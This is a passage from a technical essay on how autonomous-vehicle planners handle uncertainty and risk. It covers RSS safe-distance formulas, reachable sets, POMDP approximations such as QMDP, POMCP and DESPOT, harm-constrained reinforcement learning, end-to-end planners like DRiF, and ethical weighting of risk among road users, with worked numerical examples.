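The same rule covers cases where the car can no longer avoid a collision. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Even if the car brakes instantly at 8 m/s², it needs 12 metres to stop, so it hits her at about 21 km/h. On the illustrative curve, braking lowers the probability of serious injury from 0.61 to 0.10. If swerving at full speed would miss her seven times out of ten, the probability of serious injury would be 0.3 × 0.61 = 0.18. A planner that minimized the probability of a collision would swerve, while one that minimized expected harm would brake, making a collision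 certain but milder. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software neither swerved nor braked hard.

It is unclear how often a car can reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. Arab and colleagues ran 1,880 simulations at a T-junction, varying speed, warning time and road grip. Evasive steering avoided the collision in 81% of cases. Their intermediate mode, which limits the damage when avoidance fails, covered only 1.9% of the feasible conditions. They attribute this small share to the shape of the junction, which made stopping and steering around the obstacle about equally difficult. The share could therefore be very different in another setting, such as beside a parked van.

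### Safe distances without probabilities

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a way to choose actions without using collision probabilities. Their model, presented in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, is called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It defines how far a car must stay from others and how it must respond when the distance becomes too small. RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident, but the car could still be in one, because a car boxed in on a highway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it.

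The safe following distance covers a worst case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the model assumes possible. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time, because it has not reacted yet, and then brakes only moderately. The smallest gap that still prevents a collision is

$$d_{\min} = \max\!\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{front}}}\right)$$

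where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the rear car's acceleration during it, and $b_{\text{rear}}$ and $b_{\text{front}}$ are the braking rates. The first three terms give the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last gives the front car's stopping distance.

Naghshvar and colleagues used a response time of 0.25 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking rates of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. If both cars drive at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the rear car travels 29.4 metres before it stops and the front car travels 12.1 metres, so the safe gap is 17.4 metres. Different assumptions change it a lot:

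| Assumption | Safe gap at 50 km/h |
|---|---|
| Values above | 17.4 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 19.8 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 29.4 m |
| Rear car responds after 1 second | 34.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 4.4 m |

A short proof shows that this prevents rear-end collisions. The car starts with a safe gap. If the gap shrinks to the minimum, the car has $\rho$ seconds to react and then has to brake at the required rate. By the definition of the minimum, either the gap becomes safe again or both cars stop before they touch. In both cases, the same argument then applies again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add similar rules for sideways distances, junctions, pedestrians and hidden areas, and prove that no collisions happen if everyone follows them.

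The calculation also takes little computing power, because the car doesn't need to consider every combination of what other road users might do. It works out a separate limit on its acceleration for each of them and obeys the strictest.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that Mobileye wrote its rules as equations of motion and never formalized them as obligations and permissions, so nobody could derive their logical consequences. It supplies a formal logic for doing so. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof that the rules for following another car prevent collisions, and a method for turning the proven model into program code without losing the guarantee. The guarantee holds only under the model's assumptions, so a car in front that brakes at 10 m/s² when the model assumes at most 8 can still cause a crash.

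RSS still trades safety against progress through these assumptions. Assuming that every car in front could stop instantly, for example, would require much larger gaps in traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the assumed values, but regulators would need some idea of the probability that drivers brake very hard and the harm the resulting crashes cause.

In the parked van example, the car's permitted speed depends heavily on one assumption. RSS allows a car to assume that hidden road users will not behave unreasonably. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply this to a child behind a parked car, and let the driver assume that the child will not suddenly enter the driver's path. On that assumption, the car may keep its speed of 50 km/h. If the regulator instead required the car to be able to stop for anyone who steps out 10 metres ahead, it could drive at no more than about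 27 km/h, with the same response time and a braking rate of 4 m/s².

### Everywhere a road user could be

The computer can apply the same kind of reasoning to planned paths by using reachable sets. A reachable set contains every position a road user could reach by a given time, within assumed limits on speed and acceleration. If a planned path stays outside every other road user's reachable sets, the computer can rule out a collision without using probabilities, as long as the limits hold.

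The sets grow quickly, however. A pedestrian who can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 2 metres after one second and within 6 metres after three, which covers the width of many streets. An oncoming car travelling at 14 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s² could be anywhere along a 20-metre stretch after two seconds and a 39-metre stretch after three. A planner that avoided all these areas for several seconds would soon have the freezing robot problem.

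One remedy is to let the planner follow an ordinary forecast, and require only that it always have an emergency manoeuvre that stays clear of the reachable sets until the car has stopped. If the next planning cycle finds no new emergency manoeuvre, the car carries out the one it already has. The car could then approach the van quickly at first, but would have to slow down while it could still stop.

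Another remedy is to shrink the sets by assuming that people obey traffic rules. Geisslinger and colleagues calculate the area each road user can physically reach without breaking those rules. A collision outside that area could happen only if the other road user broke a rule. They use this to decide who is responsible for a risk, but a planner that used it to ignore such collisions would not protect someone who crosses against a red light.

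### Where each approach fails

In the Tempe crash described earlier, a planner that minimized expected harm using Uber's wrong predictions of the woman's path would have calculated almost no risk and driven on. A reachable set in which every object could move at walking pace would have included the point of impact, however the software classified her. But with such a set, a car would also have to slow down for bins and road signs close to its lane.

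In San Francisco, the danger began with a collision between two other road users. RSS checks each road user only against the car itself, so a pedestrian in the next lane who is walking away from the car need not trigger a response. Cruise's software made a similar check and did not anticipate the collision. A joint forecast could have assigned a probability to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian and throwing her into the taxi's lane, and an expected-harm planner could have slowed down in response. But the forecast would have had to include people being thrown by a collision, which a network trained on ordinary traffic has probably never encountered.

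Injury estimates matter most when a car has to choose between different collisions. RSS requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another one. Suppose a car can miss a pedestrian only by scraping along the side of a car in the next lane. The scrape has a 0.01 probability of seriously injuring someone, compared with 0.5 for hitting the pedestrian. Swerving therefore has much lower expected harm, but RSS does not permit it because the car would come too close to the one in the next lane. This restriction protects bystanders from a planner that overestimates the danger ahead and swerves into them unnecessarily.

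Rules are also easier to check after a crash. An investigator can measure whether the car kept a gap of 17.4 metres, but one crash cannot show whether a probability of 0.0016 was correct. This is a good reason to apply the rules first, as a filter, and then use expected harm to choose among the actions that pass. Abouelazm and colleagues instead build RSS distances into their reward as a penalty, which helps the software learn to keep its distance, but a large enough reward for progress can outweigh the penalty. A filter prevents this, though the designer has to decide separately what the car should do when no action passes.

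## Planning ahead fast enough to drive

The risks calculated for the parked van assume that the car picks one action and sticks to it. A real car can choose again several times a second as it sees more of the strip behind the van. A POMDP takes these later choices and observations into account, but no computer can solve one exactly for real traffic in the time available. Planners therefore simplify the problem, and some simplifications change how the car behaves around people it cannot see.

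### How fast the possibilities multiply

Suppose the car beside the van has three actions at each step, and its detector gives one of two readings, "person" or "no person". The planner has to consider every action, every reading that may follow, every action after that, and so on. With $|A|$ actions and $|\Omega|$ observations, the number of branches after $t$ steps is

$$|A|^t\,|\Omega|^t.$$

At five decisions a second, three seconds of driving take 15 steps, which gives $6^{15}$, or about 470 billion, branches. A computer that checked a billion branches per second would need almost eight minutes. If the detector could give ten readings instead of two, the same computer would need about 450,000 years.

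A designer could try to work out the whole policy before the car sets off, but the number of complete plans grows even faster. A complete plan consists of a first action and a further plan for each possible reading. If $N_t$ is the number of plans for $t$ steps, then

$$N_t = |A|\,N_{t-1}^{\,|\Omega|}.$$

With three possible actions and two possible readings at each step, there are 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three, 14 million for four and about 600 trillion for five. The software can discard plans that are not the best for any belief. Even so, Lauri and colleagues recommend exact methods only for problems with up to a few dozen states, and Schratter and colleagues' model of one car and one pedestrian had 1.5 million states.

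Faster computers will not solve this, because finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the calculation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Sunberg and Kochenderfer conclude that an efficient general method for large problems is unlikely. The PSPACE-completeness result concerns exact solutions in the worst case, so good approximations may still be possible in ordinary traffic.

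### Assuming that the uncertainty will vanish

QMDP, a shortcut from 1995, avoids the tree of observations altogether. The planner first solves the easier problem in which the vehicle always knows the state. This gives $Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$, the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly afterwards. It then averages these costs over the belief and picks the action with the lowest average:

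$$\min_{a} \sum_s b(s)\, Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$$

This amounts to assuming that the vehicle is uncertain now but will know the true state after its next action. Under that assumption, there is no reason for the planner to choose an otherwise worse action to gather information.

Suppose a car is waiting to pull out of a side road, and a wall hides the traffic on the main road. The chance that a vehicle is approaching stays at 5% from one second to the next, because new vehicles arrive as others pass. The car can go, stay where it is, or creep forward until its sensors can see past the wall. Pulling out in front of an approaching vehicle carries a penalty of 1,000 points. The penalty for staying is 1 point for the lost second, and the penalty for creeping is 1.5, because the car's nose sticks out into the road a little. Once the car has detected an approaching vehicle, waiting for it to pass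 adds another 4 points on average. These numbers are illustrative.

| Action | QMDP's estimate | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 | 50 |
| Stay | 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.2 | 2.7, if the car creeps forward next |
| Creep | 1.5 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.7 | 1.7 |

QMDP chooses to stay because it assumes that the traffic will be fully visible after either action, and staying has the lower penalty. A second later the wall still blocks the view and the calculation gives the same result, so the car never leaves the side road. Creeping is the best choice because it is the only action that reveals the traffic. If the designer also rewarded progress, creeping might have a lower net penalty than staying, and QMDP would then creep forward, but without accounting for the information the car gains by doing so.

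Planners that keep track of future uncertainty can choose information-gathering actions, which are useful partly for what the car learns from them. Lauri and colleagues describe a car that does not know whether a pedestrian intends to cross, and acts to find out when the benefit of knowing outweighs the drawbacks of the action.

### Searching the tree by simulation

Online tree search explores only a small part of the tree, starting from the current belief. One widely used method, POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), repeats this loop:

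1. Draw one state at random from the belief. In the van scene, after the detection, about one draw in five contains a pedestrian.
2. Choose an action, simulate the next state and sensor reading, and follow the branch for that action and reading. Continue until the simulation reaches a branch that is not yet in the tree.
3. Add that branch.
4. Simulate the remaining seconds with a simple rule, such as "keep your speed and brake for anything ahead", and add up the costs.
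5. Update the average cost of every action taken on the way.

When time runs out, the car takes the first action with the lowest average cost. It then gets a new observation, updates its belief and starts again.

This method correctly estimates the value of creeping forward. If the car creeps forward, simulations with an approaching vehicle produce a different sensor reading from those with a clear road, so they follow different branches and the planner can learn to wait in one and go in the other. If the car stays put, both kinds of simulation follow the same branch, where going is still dangerous.

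In step 2, the computer has to divide its limited time between promising actions and those it has hardly tried. It picks the action with the lowest value of

$$\bar C(a) - c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_a}},$$

where $\bar C(a)$ is the average cost of the action so far, $N_a$ is how often the computer has tried it, $N$ is the total number of tries and $c$ sets how much to explore. Suppose the computer has tried slowing down 180 times, at an average cost of 2.0, and moving over 20 times, at an average cost of 2.3. With $c = 1$, slowing down scores 1.83 and moving over 1.79, so the next simulation tries moving over although it has looked worse so far.

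Tree search can miss unlikely dangers, as can any method that relies on random samples. DESPOT, another common method, draws a fixed number of scenarios in advance and builds the tree only from those. With $K$ scenarios, the tree has at most $|A|^t K$ branches at step $t$, however many different readings the sensors can give. But in the van example, the probability that a pedestrian is present and steps out is 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002. With 500 scenarios, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains this event, in which case the planner would not slow down for it. A designer can reduce this risk by drawing more scenarios in which a pedestrian steps out and giving each of them less weight to compensate.

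### What it is worth to know the other drivers

Sunberg and Kochenderfer also tested how much these approximations matter in a 2020 freeway simulation with three lane changes in 1,000 metres. All five planners used tree search with 1,000 simulations per decision, but they differed in how they treated other drivers' hidden traits, such as preferred following distance. The researchers ran each planner through 5,000 simulations at each of several weightings of safety against success.

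| Planner | Assumption about other drivers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal drivers | everyone has average traits | often reached the lane, but caused many unsafe situations |
| Random traits | each driver's traits change at random at every step | could be very safe, but never reached the lane in more than 80% of runs |
| Best estimate | each driver has exactly the traits estimated so far | usually better than the first two, but overconfident |
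| QMDP | traits are uncertain now but known after one step | safer than the best estimate |
| Full tree search | traits stay uncertain and show gradually in behaviour | as good as QMDP or better |

The planner that treated drivers' traits as random was too cautious because it could not learn about drivers from their behavior. Its model allowed for a driver who had just left a generous gap to tailgate a moment later.

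The more elaborate planners' gains depended on how the drivers' traits were related. When the traits were independent, QMDP did much better than planning on the best estimate, and full tree search did much better than QMDP. When fast drivers always followed closely and braked late too, the car could infer nearly all of a driver's other traits from their speed. The three planners that learned from behaviour then performed about equally well, and almost as well as one that knew every driver's traits from the start. The experiment also did little to test full tree search's main advantage over QMDP, which is choosing actions to gain information, because the car could learn about other drivers just by watching them. A blind corner, where the car has to edge forward to see, would have been a harder test for QMDP.

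Sunberg and Kochenderfer also tested the planners with wrong assumptions about how much drivers differ. Performance fell considerably when the simulated drivers varied more than the planner assumed, but hardly fell when they varied less. The researchers therefore recommend assuming a wide range of behaviour.

In a 2018 study at Qualcomm, Naghshvar and colleagues added their variance penalty to QMDP. Their planner runs a separate tree search for each of a few carefully chosen states and averages the results. In their test with a stationary object on a highway, two states were enough: an object at the limit of the sensors' range, and a clear road. A planner that always assumed a clear road drove at 29 m/s and could not avoid a crash if the sensors reached less than 53 metres, the distance a car needs to stop from that speed when braking at 8 m/s². A planner that always assumed an object drove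 much more slowly all the time. The risk-averse planner drove at a speed between the two.

They also simulated a car on a highway approaching a ramp, where trees partly hid a merging vehicle. The first measurements of the merging vehicle's speed were too low. A planner that treated them as exact accelerated to get ahead, then braked hard once the error became clear, leaving the car only 16 metres from the other vehicle at the merge point. The risk-averse planner also considered higher and lower speeds for the merging vehicle, and kept a gap of 31 metres. With perfect measurements, the gap was 29 metres. These figures come from a single run in which the measurements erred in the dangerous direction, so they illustrate the method's purpose but are weak evidence of its average performance.

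Naghshvar and colleagues found that ordinary tree search works poorly with QMDP. Tree search soon stops exploring an action that looks bad, so its estimate of that action's value remains rough. A rough estimate is good enough when the planner needs only the best action in one state, but QMDP averages each action's value over several states, and an action that is terrible in one may be excellent in another. With ordinary tree search, the car kept accelerating and braking. Trying all the first actions about equally often solved this but required more computation.

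### Choosing among whole manoeuvres

A planner can also look further ahead by using longer actions. Zhang and colleagues, whose quick check for dangerous intentions reduces the number of forecasts, did this in 2020. Their actions are manoeuvres such as "keep the lane" or "change to the left lane", performed while speeding up, slowing down or holding a steady speed. Each lasts two seconds, so four in a row cover eight seconds.

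Nine such actions would still allow 729 different plans after the manoeuvre already under way. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow only one change of action per plan. With $|A|$ actions and $h$ stages, this leaves

$$(|A|-1)(h-2)+|A|$$

plans, or 25 in this case. They argue that human drivers rarely consider more than one change at a time either. The software plans again 20 times a second, so the car can still carry out complicated manoeuvres by combining successive plans. But the planner cannot evaluate two changes together. To pass a parked van, for example, a car has to move out and then back in, and no single plan includes both. It may therefore move out without having checked whether it will be able to return.

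They compared their planner with an earlier one that keeps the same manoeuvre for all eight seconds, and with a version of their own planner without the check for dangerous intentions. The simulations used two tracks, one with dense merging traffic and one ring road:

| Track | Planner | Share of time too close to another vehicle | Average speed | Uncomfortable braking per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
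| Merging | One fixed manoeuvre | 4.8% | 4.9 m/s | 1.85 |
| Merging | One change, no check | 4.3% | 5.3 m/s | 2.50 |
| Merging | One change, with check | 2.5% | 4.9 m/s | 0.38 |
| Ring | One fixed manoeuvre | 4.2% | 13.4 m/s | 1.09 |
| Ring | One change, no check | 3.0% | 14.4 m/s | 1.41 |
| Ring | One change, with check | 0.3% | 12.9 m/s | 0.48 |

With more freedom to choose, the car drove faster but less smoothly, because it sometimes took gaps that other drivers then closed. The check removed most of these mistakes. On the ring road, some of the improvement may come from driving more slowly, but the car was only 4% slower than with the fixed manoeuvre.

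Zhang and colleagues also ran the planner on recorded sensor data from a real automated vehicle. In one scene, the planner recognised that the car ahead might do something dangerous after a lane change. In another, it chose to slow down when a driver cut in aggressively. The planner's decisions had no effect on the recorded traffic, and the researchers reported only these examples, without success rates. The test therefore shows that the software can handle noisy sensor data, but not that it would have driven the vehicle safely. The researchers planned to test the planner in control of a real vehicle in later work.

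### Improving one path again and again

Model-predictive control looks for the best single sequence of actions over the next few seconds, carries out the first action, and then optimises again with the latest observation. With three actions and 15 steps, there are 14 million sequences instead of 470 billion branches. Planners usually treat steering and acceleration as continuous and improve a rough path in small steps. This is fast, but the result depends on where the search starts. If the first path passes an obstacle on the left, small changes will not turn it into a path on the right.

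A fixed sequence also can't depend on what the car's sensors detect along the way. At the blind corner, the best sequence over eight seconds is to stay, with a penalty of 8 points. Creeping and then going has a penalty of 51.5, because the planner has to commit to going before the sensors can detect whether a vehicle is coming. This planner and QMDP both keep the car in the side road, for opposite reasons. QMDP assumes that all uncertainty will be resolved in the next second, while the fixed sequence ignores later observations. Over 60 seconds, staying would have a penalty of 60 points, and the best fixed sequence would be to pull out blind, with a penalty of 50.

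A designer can fix this by having the planner compute two paths that share the same beginning. Both start by creeping forward, then one goes and the other waits. The planner now takes into account that it can choose between them after the car has looked, which lowers the expected cost to 1.7 points. Each further possibility needs its own path, so the designer has to decide which ones matter enough to include.

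These basic methods are still used, for example in Tolksdorf and colleagues' 2025 overtaking planner and Chen, Huang and Chen's 2026 pedestrian planner. But many researchers now try to avoid searching while the car drives by training a network in advance.

### Learning to limit harm

A trained network can choose an action almost immediately because the slow trial and error has already taken place in simulation. Li and Okhrin used this approach in 2025, with a penalty based on estimated harm. Their software chooses a sideways position, a speed and how long to take to reach them, up to two seconds. A formula turns these choices into a smooth path, which conventional controllers follow. The network also stores information from recent observations, which partly replaces an explicit belief.

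They trained the software as a constrained Markov decision process, which maximizes progress while keeping total harm below a limit. The training solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[\,J(\pi) - \lambda\,(D(\pi) - \eta)\,\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward for driving well, $D$ is the expected total cost from harm, and $\eta$ is the limit. While the cost is above the limit, the training raises $\lambda$, which makes harm more expensive. Once the cost falls below the limit, $\lambda$ drops again. The designer sets the limit, and the training finds a price for harm that makes the software respect it.

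Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the harm cost is close to zero most of the time and the network has little to learn from. Li and Okhrin made the software revisit experiences more often if it had predicted their reward or cost badly. They trained it on 1,300 traffic scenes from Waymo's public dataset in a simulator and tested it on 75 others. These are the average risk scores with their strictest limit. In the four versions that took harm into account, the cost covered all road users:

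| Version | Risk to others | Risk to the car itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Harm subtracted from the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Harm limit, but no memory | 0.213 | 0.046 |
| Harm limit, but no extra practice on surprising moments | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| Full method | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The full method reduced the risk to others by 82% compared with the ordinary reward. In one test scene, the car was behind a cyclist on a narrow road with dense oncoming traffic. With the full method, the car stayed behind the cyclist, while with the three other versions shown, it tried to squeeze past. All versions received similar rewards in training, so the lower risk doesn't seem to come from the car simply not driving.

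Li and Okhrin also trained a version that considered only the risk to the car itself. With two of the three limits they tried, this version exposed the car to more risk than the version that protected everyone. With the loosest limit, it exposed the car to less risk, at 0.025 against 0.031. The evidence is therefore mixed for their conclusion that considerate driving also benefits the car.

The ordinary reward is a weak baseline because it gives 25 points for arriving and takes away only 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. By Knox and colleagues' test, which compares driving with staying parked, driving would score higher as long as fewer than five in eight trips ended in such a collision. The version that subtracts harm from the reward is a more informative baseline, and the full method still cut the risk to others by more than half compared with it.

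A more serious weakness is how the study predicted the movements of pedestrians and cyclists. A neural network forecast the paths of vehicles, but for pedestrians and cyclists Li and Okhrin took the paths these people actually followed and added random noise. These forecasts are always centred on the true path, so they can't miss somebody who unexpectedly steps into the road. They determined the harm cost during training and the risk scores in the test, although the driving software did not receive them as an input. The results therefore do not show how well the method would work with real forecasts of the people it is most meant to protect. The simulation also assumed that the car perceives everyone around it correctly, so it did not test what happens when someone is hidden behind a van.

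The risk scores are also limited because the software was trained and tested with the same formula. As in the van example, that formula assigns zero risk when the predicted average paths don't overlap. Software that learned to exploit this flaw would score well without being safer.

### From sensor data straight to a path

End-to-end planners replace the whole chain from sensing to planning with one trained model. It takes in camera images, a route and often lidar readings, and outputs the path to follow. UniAD, an influential model from 2023, still produced detections and forecasts as intermediate steps, but all its parts were trained together to improve the final path. In 2025 and 2026, researchers added world models and networks that generate several candidate paths.

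Most of these models learn by imitating recorded drivers. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that imitation doesn't teach a network which places are dangerous or why. For instance, a recording shows that a driver kept left, but not that the driver was avoiding a pedestrian on the right. Their model, DRiF, therefore also learns a risk field, a map of the surroundings with a risk score for every place.

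There are no true risk values to train such a map on, so Tian and colleagues used comparisons. For each moment in the training data, they picked 300 places around the car and compared them in pairs. A place where the car and another road user might be at the same time ranks highest. Next comes a place that both might pass through at different times, and then one that only another road user might occupy. If $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the network's scores for two places and the first is riskier, the penalty during training is

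$$\max\big(0,\ m - (r_i - r_j)\big).$$

With a required margin $m$ of 1 (an illustrative value), scores of 2.0 and 1.5 give a penalty of 0.5, and scores of 3.0 and 1.5 give none. The car completed 76% of the test routes successfully after training on comparisons, up from 70% with hand-made risk values.

They tested DRiF on 220 routes in CARLA, a driving simulator, against TransFuser++, the strongest earlier model in their comparison:

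| Model | Input | Successful routes | Routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | one moment | 69.1% | 20.5% |
| DRiF | one moment | 67.3% | 25.5% |
| TransFuser++ | four moments | 69.1% | 22.7% |
| DRiF | four moments | 75.9% | 15.9% |

With four successive moments as input, DRiF had collisions on 35 routes and TransFuser++ on 50. With only one, DRiF did worse. A risk field that depends on where others are heading probably needs several moments to work, since a single image doesn't show motion. The gap of 15 routes is small enough that chance could explain a good part of it. DRiF still collided on almost one route in six, which is far too often for a real vehicle, even though the routes are difficult by design.

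Tian and colleagues also removed the risk field from their model, and the share of successful routes fell from 76% to 45%. TransFuser++, however, reached 69% without a risk field. The second stage of DRiF's training drops the object-detection tasks, so removing the risk comparisons left little to train the network to attend to other road users. The large drop probably reflects this gap in training as well as the value of the risk scores.

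The three comparisons fix only the order of DRiF's scores, so a score of 4 doesn't mean twice the danger of a score of 2. The scores therefore don't measure expected harm, and a planner can't multiply them by a probability, add them up over people or weigh them against a delay. None of the comparisons depends on how badly a collision would injure someone, so a pedestrian and a lorry can get the same score. DRiF also doesn't check its chosen path against the risk field. The field influences the path only because both come from the same internal features, so the network could still choose a path through a place it scores as dangerous.

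Other researchers use the map more directly. RiskMM, published in 2026 and mentioned by Tian and colleagues, feeds a learned risk map into a model-predictive controller. An engineer can then see which risk values led to a path and test whether a higher value would have changed it.

### What companies have disclosed

Crash investigations have revealed some of what companies' software calculates. Cruise's deployed taxis estimated the severity of a collision after impact. That calculation uses estimated harm, but it differs from comparing the expected harm of planned paths before a collision. The public version of Cruise's crash report is partly redacted, so readers cannot tell from it whether the planner also made that comparison.

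One of the main reasons to estimate harm is to make a collision less severe, but the NTSB found that Uber's test car in Tempe was not designed to brake hard for that purpose alone.

Mobileye and Qualcomm have published planning methods. Mobileye's formulas for RSS contain no probabilities or injury estimates. Qualcomm's planner, by Naghshvar and colleagues, includes a crash penalty that depends on speed, a rough stand-in for harm, but they reported only simulations.

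These documents all describe software from 2017 to 2023, and a company may estimate injuries without publishing how, so they are weak evidence about the vehicles that carry passengers in 2026. To find out whether one of those vehicles weighs expected injuries, an outside investigator would need its planner's cost function or, for an end-to-end model, the training objectives.

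## Dividing risk among road users

If the car beside the van moves over instead of keeping its speed, the risk to the pedestrian falls from 0.0008 to 0.0004, but the car's occupant and the oncoming driver each face a new risk of 0.00006. The total risk is still lower, so a planner that minimizes expected harm ranks moving over above keeping speed. However, the oncoming driver gains nothing from the manoeuvre and has not agreed to it.

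### Trolley cases and everyday risks

Philosophers often approach such trade-offs through the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Writers on autonomous vehicles replace the tram with a car that cannot avoid hitting somebody.

Roff argues that trolley cases distract from the design choices that matter. She points out that a car makes a long series of uncertain choices, and she also raises a problem with training. Software that learns from rewards would have to go through a trolley case hundreds or thousands of times, and somebody would first have to specify which outcome is right. She thinks surveys cannot settle this, because they measure what people think, which may differ from what morality requires. She also argues that the dilemma disappears under some moral theories. If only consequences count,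 the car should save the larger number, and if killing is never permissible, the numbers do not matter.

Roff quotes an earlier defence of trolley cases by the philosopher Patrick Lin (2017). Lin concedes that unavoidable crashes may be rare, but thinks the cases isolate assumptions a designer has to make about whether the number of people harmed matters and whether killing is worse than letting die. He adds that programmers, unlike a driver in an emergency, have time to get the answer right and therefore bear more responsibility for a bad outcome.

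A planner can't directly use the answer to a trolley case, because the answer contains no probabilities. But a designer who adds up everyone's risk assumes that the number of people at risk matters and that a risk the car creates counts the same as one it fails to prevent. Trolley cases make those assumptions easier to notice.

In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) reviews a book in which Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair conclude that a car may change direction to avoid greater harm but may not use a person as a means of preventing that harm. In their example of using a person this way, the only way to save five pedestrians from an empty runaway car is to steer a small car with one passenger into its path. Hölzer objects that philosophers have never agreed on why the two cases differ, and that such examples assume abilities that real vehicles lack. He argues that cars should brake by default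 in a crash rather than swerve. This default would work well beside the van, where slowing down has the lowest total risk and puts none on the drivers, but badly in the earlier case of a car that can miss a pedestrian only by scraping another car.

Risk management, which compares actions by their expected harm, is an alternative to both trolley cases and fixed defaults, and it also covers ordinary driving. But it does not settle who should bear the risk.

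Suppose an autonomous car is driving between a lorry on its left and a small car on its right. It can stay in the middle of its lane or move slightly to the right, which makes a collision with the lorry less likely and one with the small car more likely. These are illustrative numbers of serious injuries per billion such encounters:

| Position | Autonomous car's occupant | Lorry driver | Small car's driver | Total |
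|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane | 2,400 | 80 | 800 | 3,280 |
| Slightly to the right | 1,600 | 40 | 1,200 | 2,840 |

Moving to the right prevents 440 injuries but increases the risk to the small car's driver by 50%. No collision is inevitable here, but the car still has to choose a position in its lane, and over billions of encounters that choice determines who gets hurt.

### Four principles in one formula

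Geisslinger and colleagues designed their planner to divide risk fairly, by combining four principles in one cost function:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

The weights $w$ set how much each principle counts. The preprint has $J_B$ instead of $J_R$ in the last term, but that must be a misprint, because with $J_B$ the first and last terms would cancel.

$J_B$ stands for total risk. It is the average of the risks $R_i$ to all $n$ people on the scene:

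$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i$$

$J_E$ stands for equality. It is the average difference between the risks to any two people:

$$J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|$$

$J_M$ protects the worst-off person, an idea that Geisslinger and colleagues take from the philosopher John Rawls. It is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable, raised to a power $\gamma$ of at least 1:

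$$J_M = \big(\max_i H_i\big)^{\gamma}$$

$J_R$ stands for responsibility. It reduces the weight of a person's risk if that person helped to create it:

$$J_R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i R_i, \qquad 0 \le r_i < 1$$

The preprint leaves out the division by $n$ here. Without it, in a scene with three people, the planner would lower its cost by increasing the risk to anyone whose responsibility $r_i$ was above one third. Geisslinger and colleagues state that the planner should never try to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit, so the formula needs the division to be consistent with their text.

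For the van example, with risks given as expected serious injuries per 100,000 encounters, the first three principles give:

| Action | Pedestrian | Own occupant | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Average difference | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 80 | 0 | 0 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 0.5 |
| Slow down | 12 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Move over | 40 | 6 | 6 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 0.5 |

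Slowing down is best on every measure. If the car can't slow down because another driver is close behind, moving over is better than the other remaining action for total risk and equality, but the two are equal under the worst-off principle.

The worst-off principle is hard to combine with the others because it ignores probability. With γ = 1, keeping speed scores 0.5 on this measure and slowing down scores 0.2, a difference of 0.3. The difference in average risk is only about 0.0002, so with equal weights the choice would depend almost entirely on the greatest possible harm. Geisslinger and colleagues introduced the power γ to reduce this effect. With γ = 12, a harm of 0.5 becomes 0.00024, which is comparable to the average risk, but a harm of 0.2 becomes 0.000000004 and has almost no effect. The designer also needs a cutoff for collisions that are too improbable to consider, since a normally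 distributed forecast gives every collision a probability above zero.

A road user may bear responsibility for breaking a traffic rule, driving a heavy vehicle that endangers others, or having had more opportunity to avoid the collision, like a driver who runs into the car in front. Geisslinger and colleagues want to discourage people from abusing a car's caution, for example by stepping out in front of it because they know it will stop. If the car beside the van can't slow down, and only total risk and responsibility count, moving over is better unless the software assigns the pedestrian a responsibility above 0.7. In that case, the car would keep its speed instead of moving over, and leave her with twice the risk.

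They do not say how much responsibility a given violation should carry. They also acknowledge that sensors cannot distinguish someone who runs into the road carelessly from someone running for their life.

### When the principles conflict

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded to the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, where the planner had also appeared. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), critics of the planner say that it takes some principles out of context and that the principles may directly oppose each other in certain situations.

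The van example shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose that the belief in a hidden pedestrian is 0.02 instead of 0.20, and that the car again cannot slow down:

| Action | Pedestrian | Own occupant | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Average difference | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Move over | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

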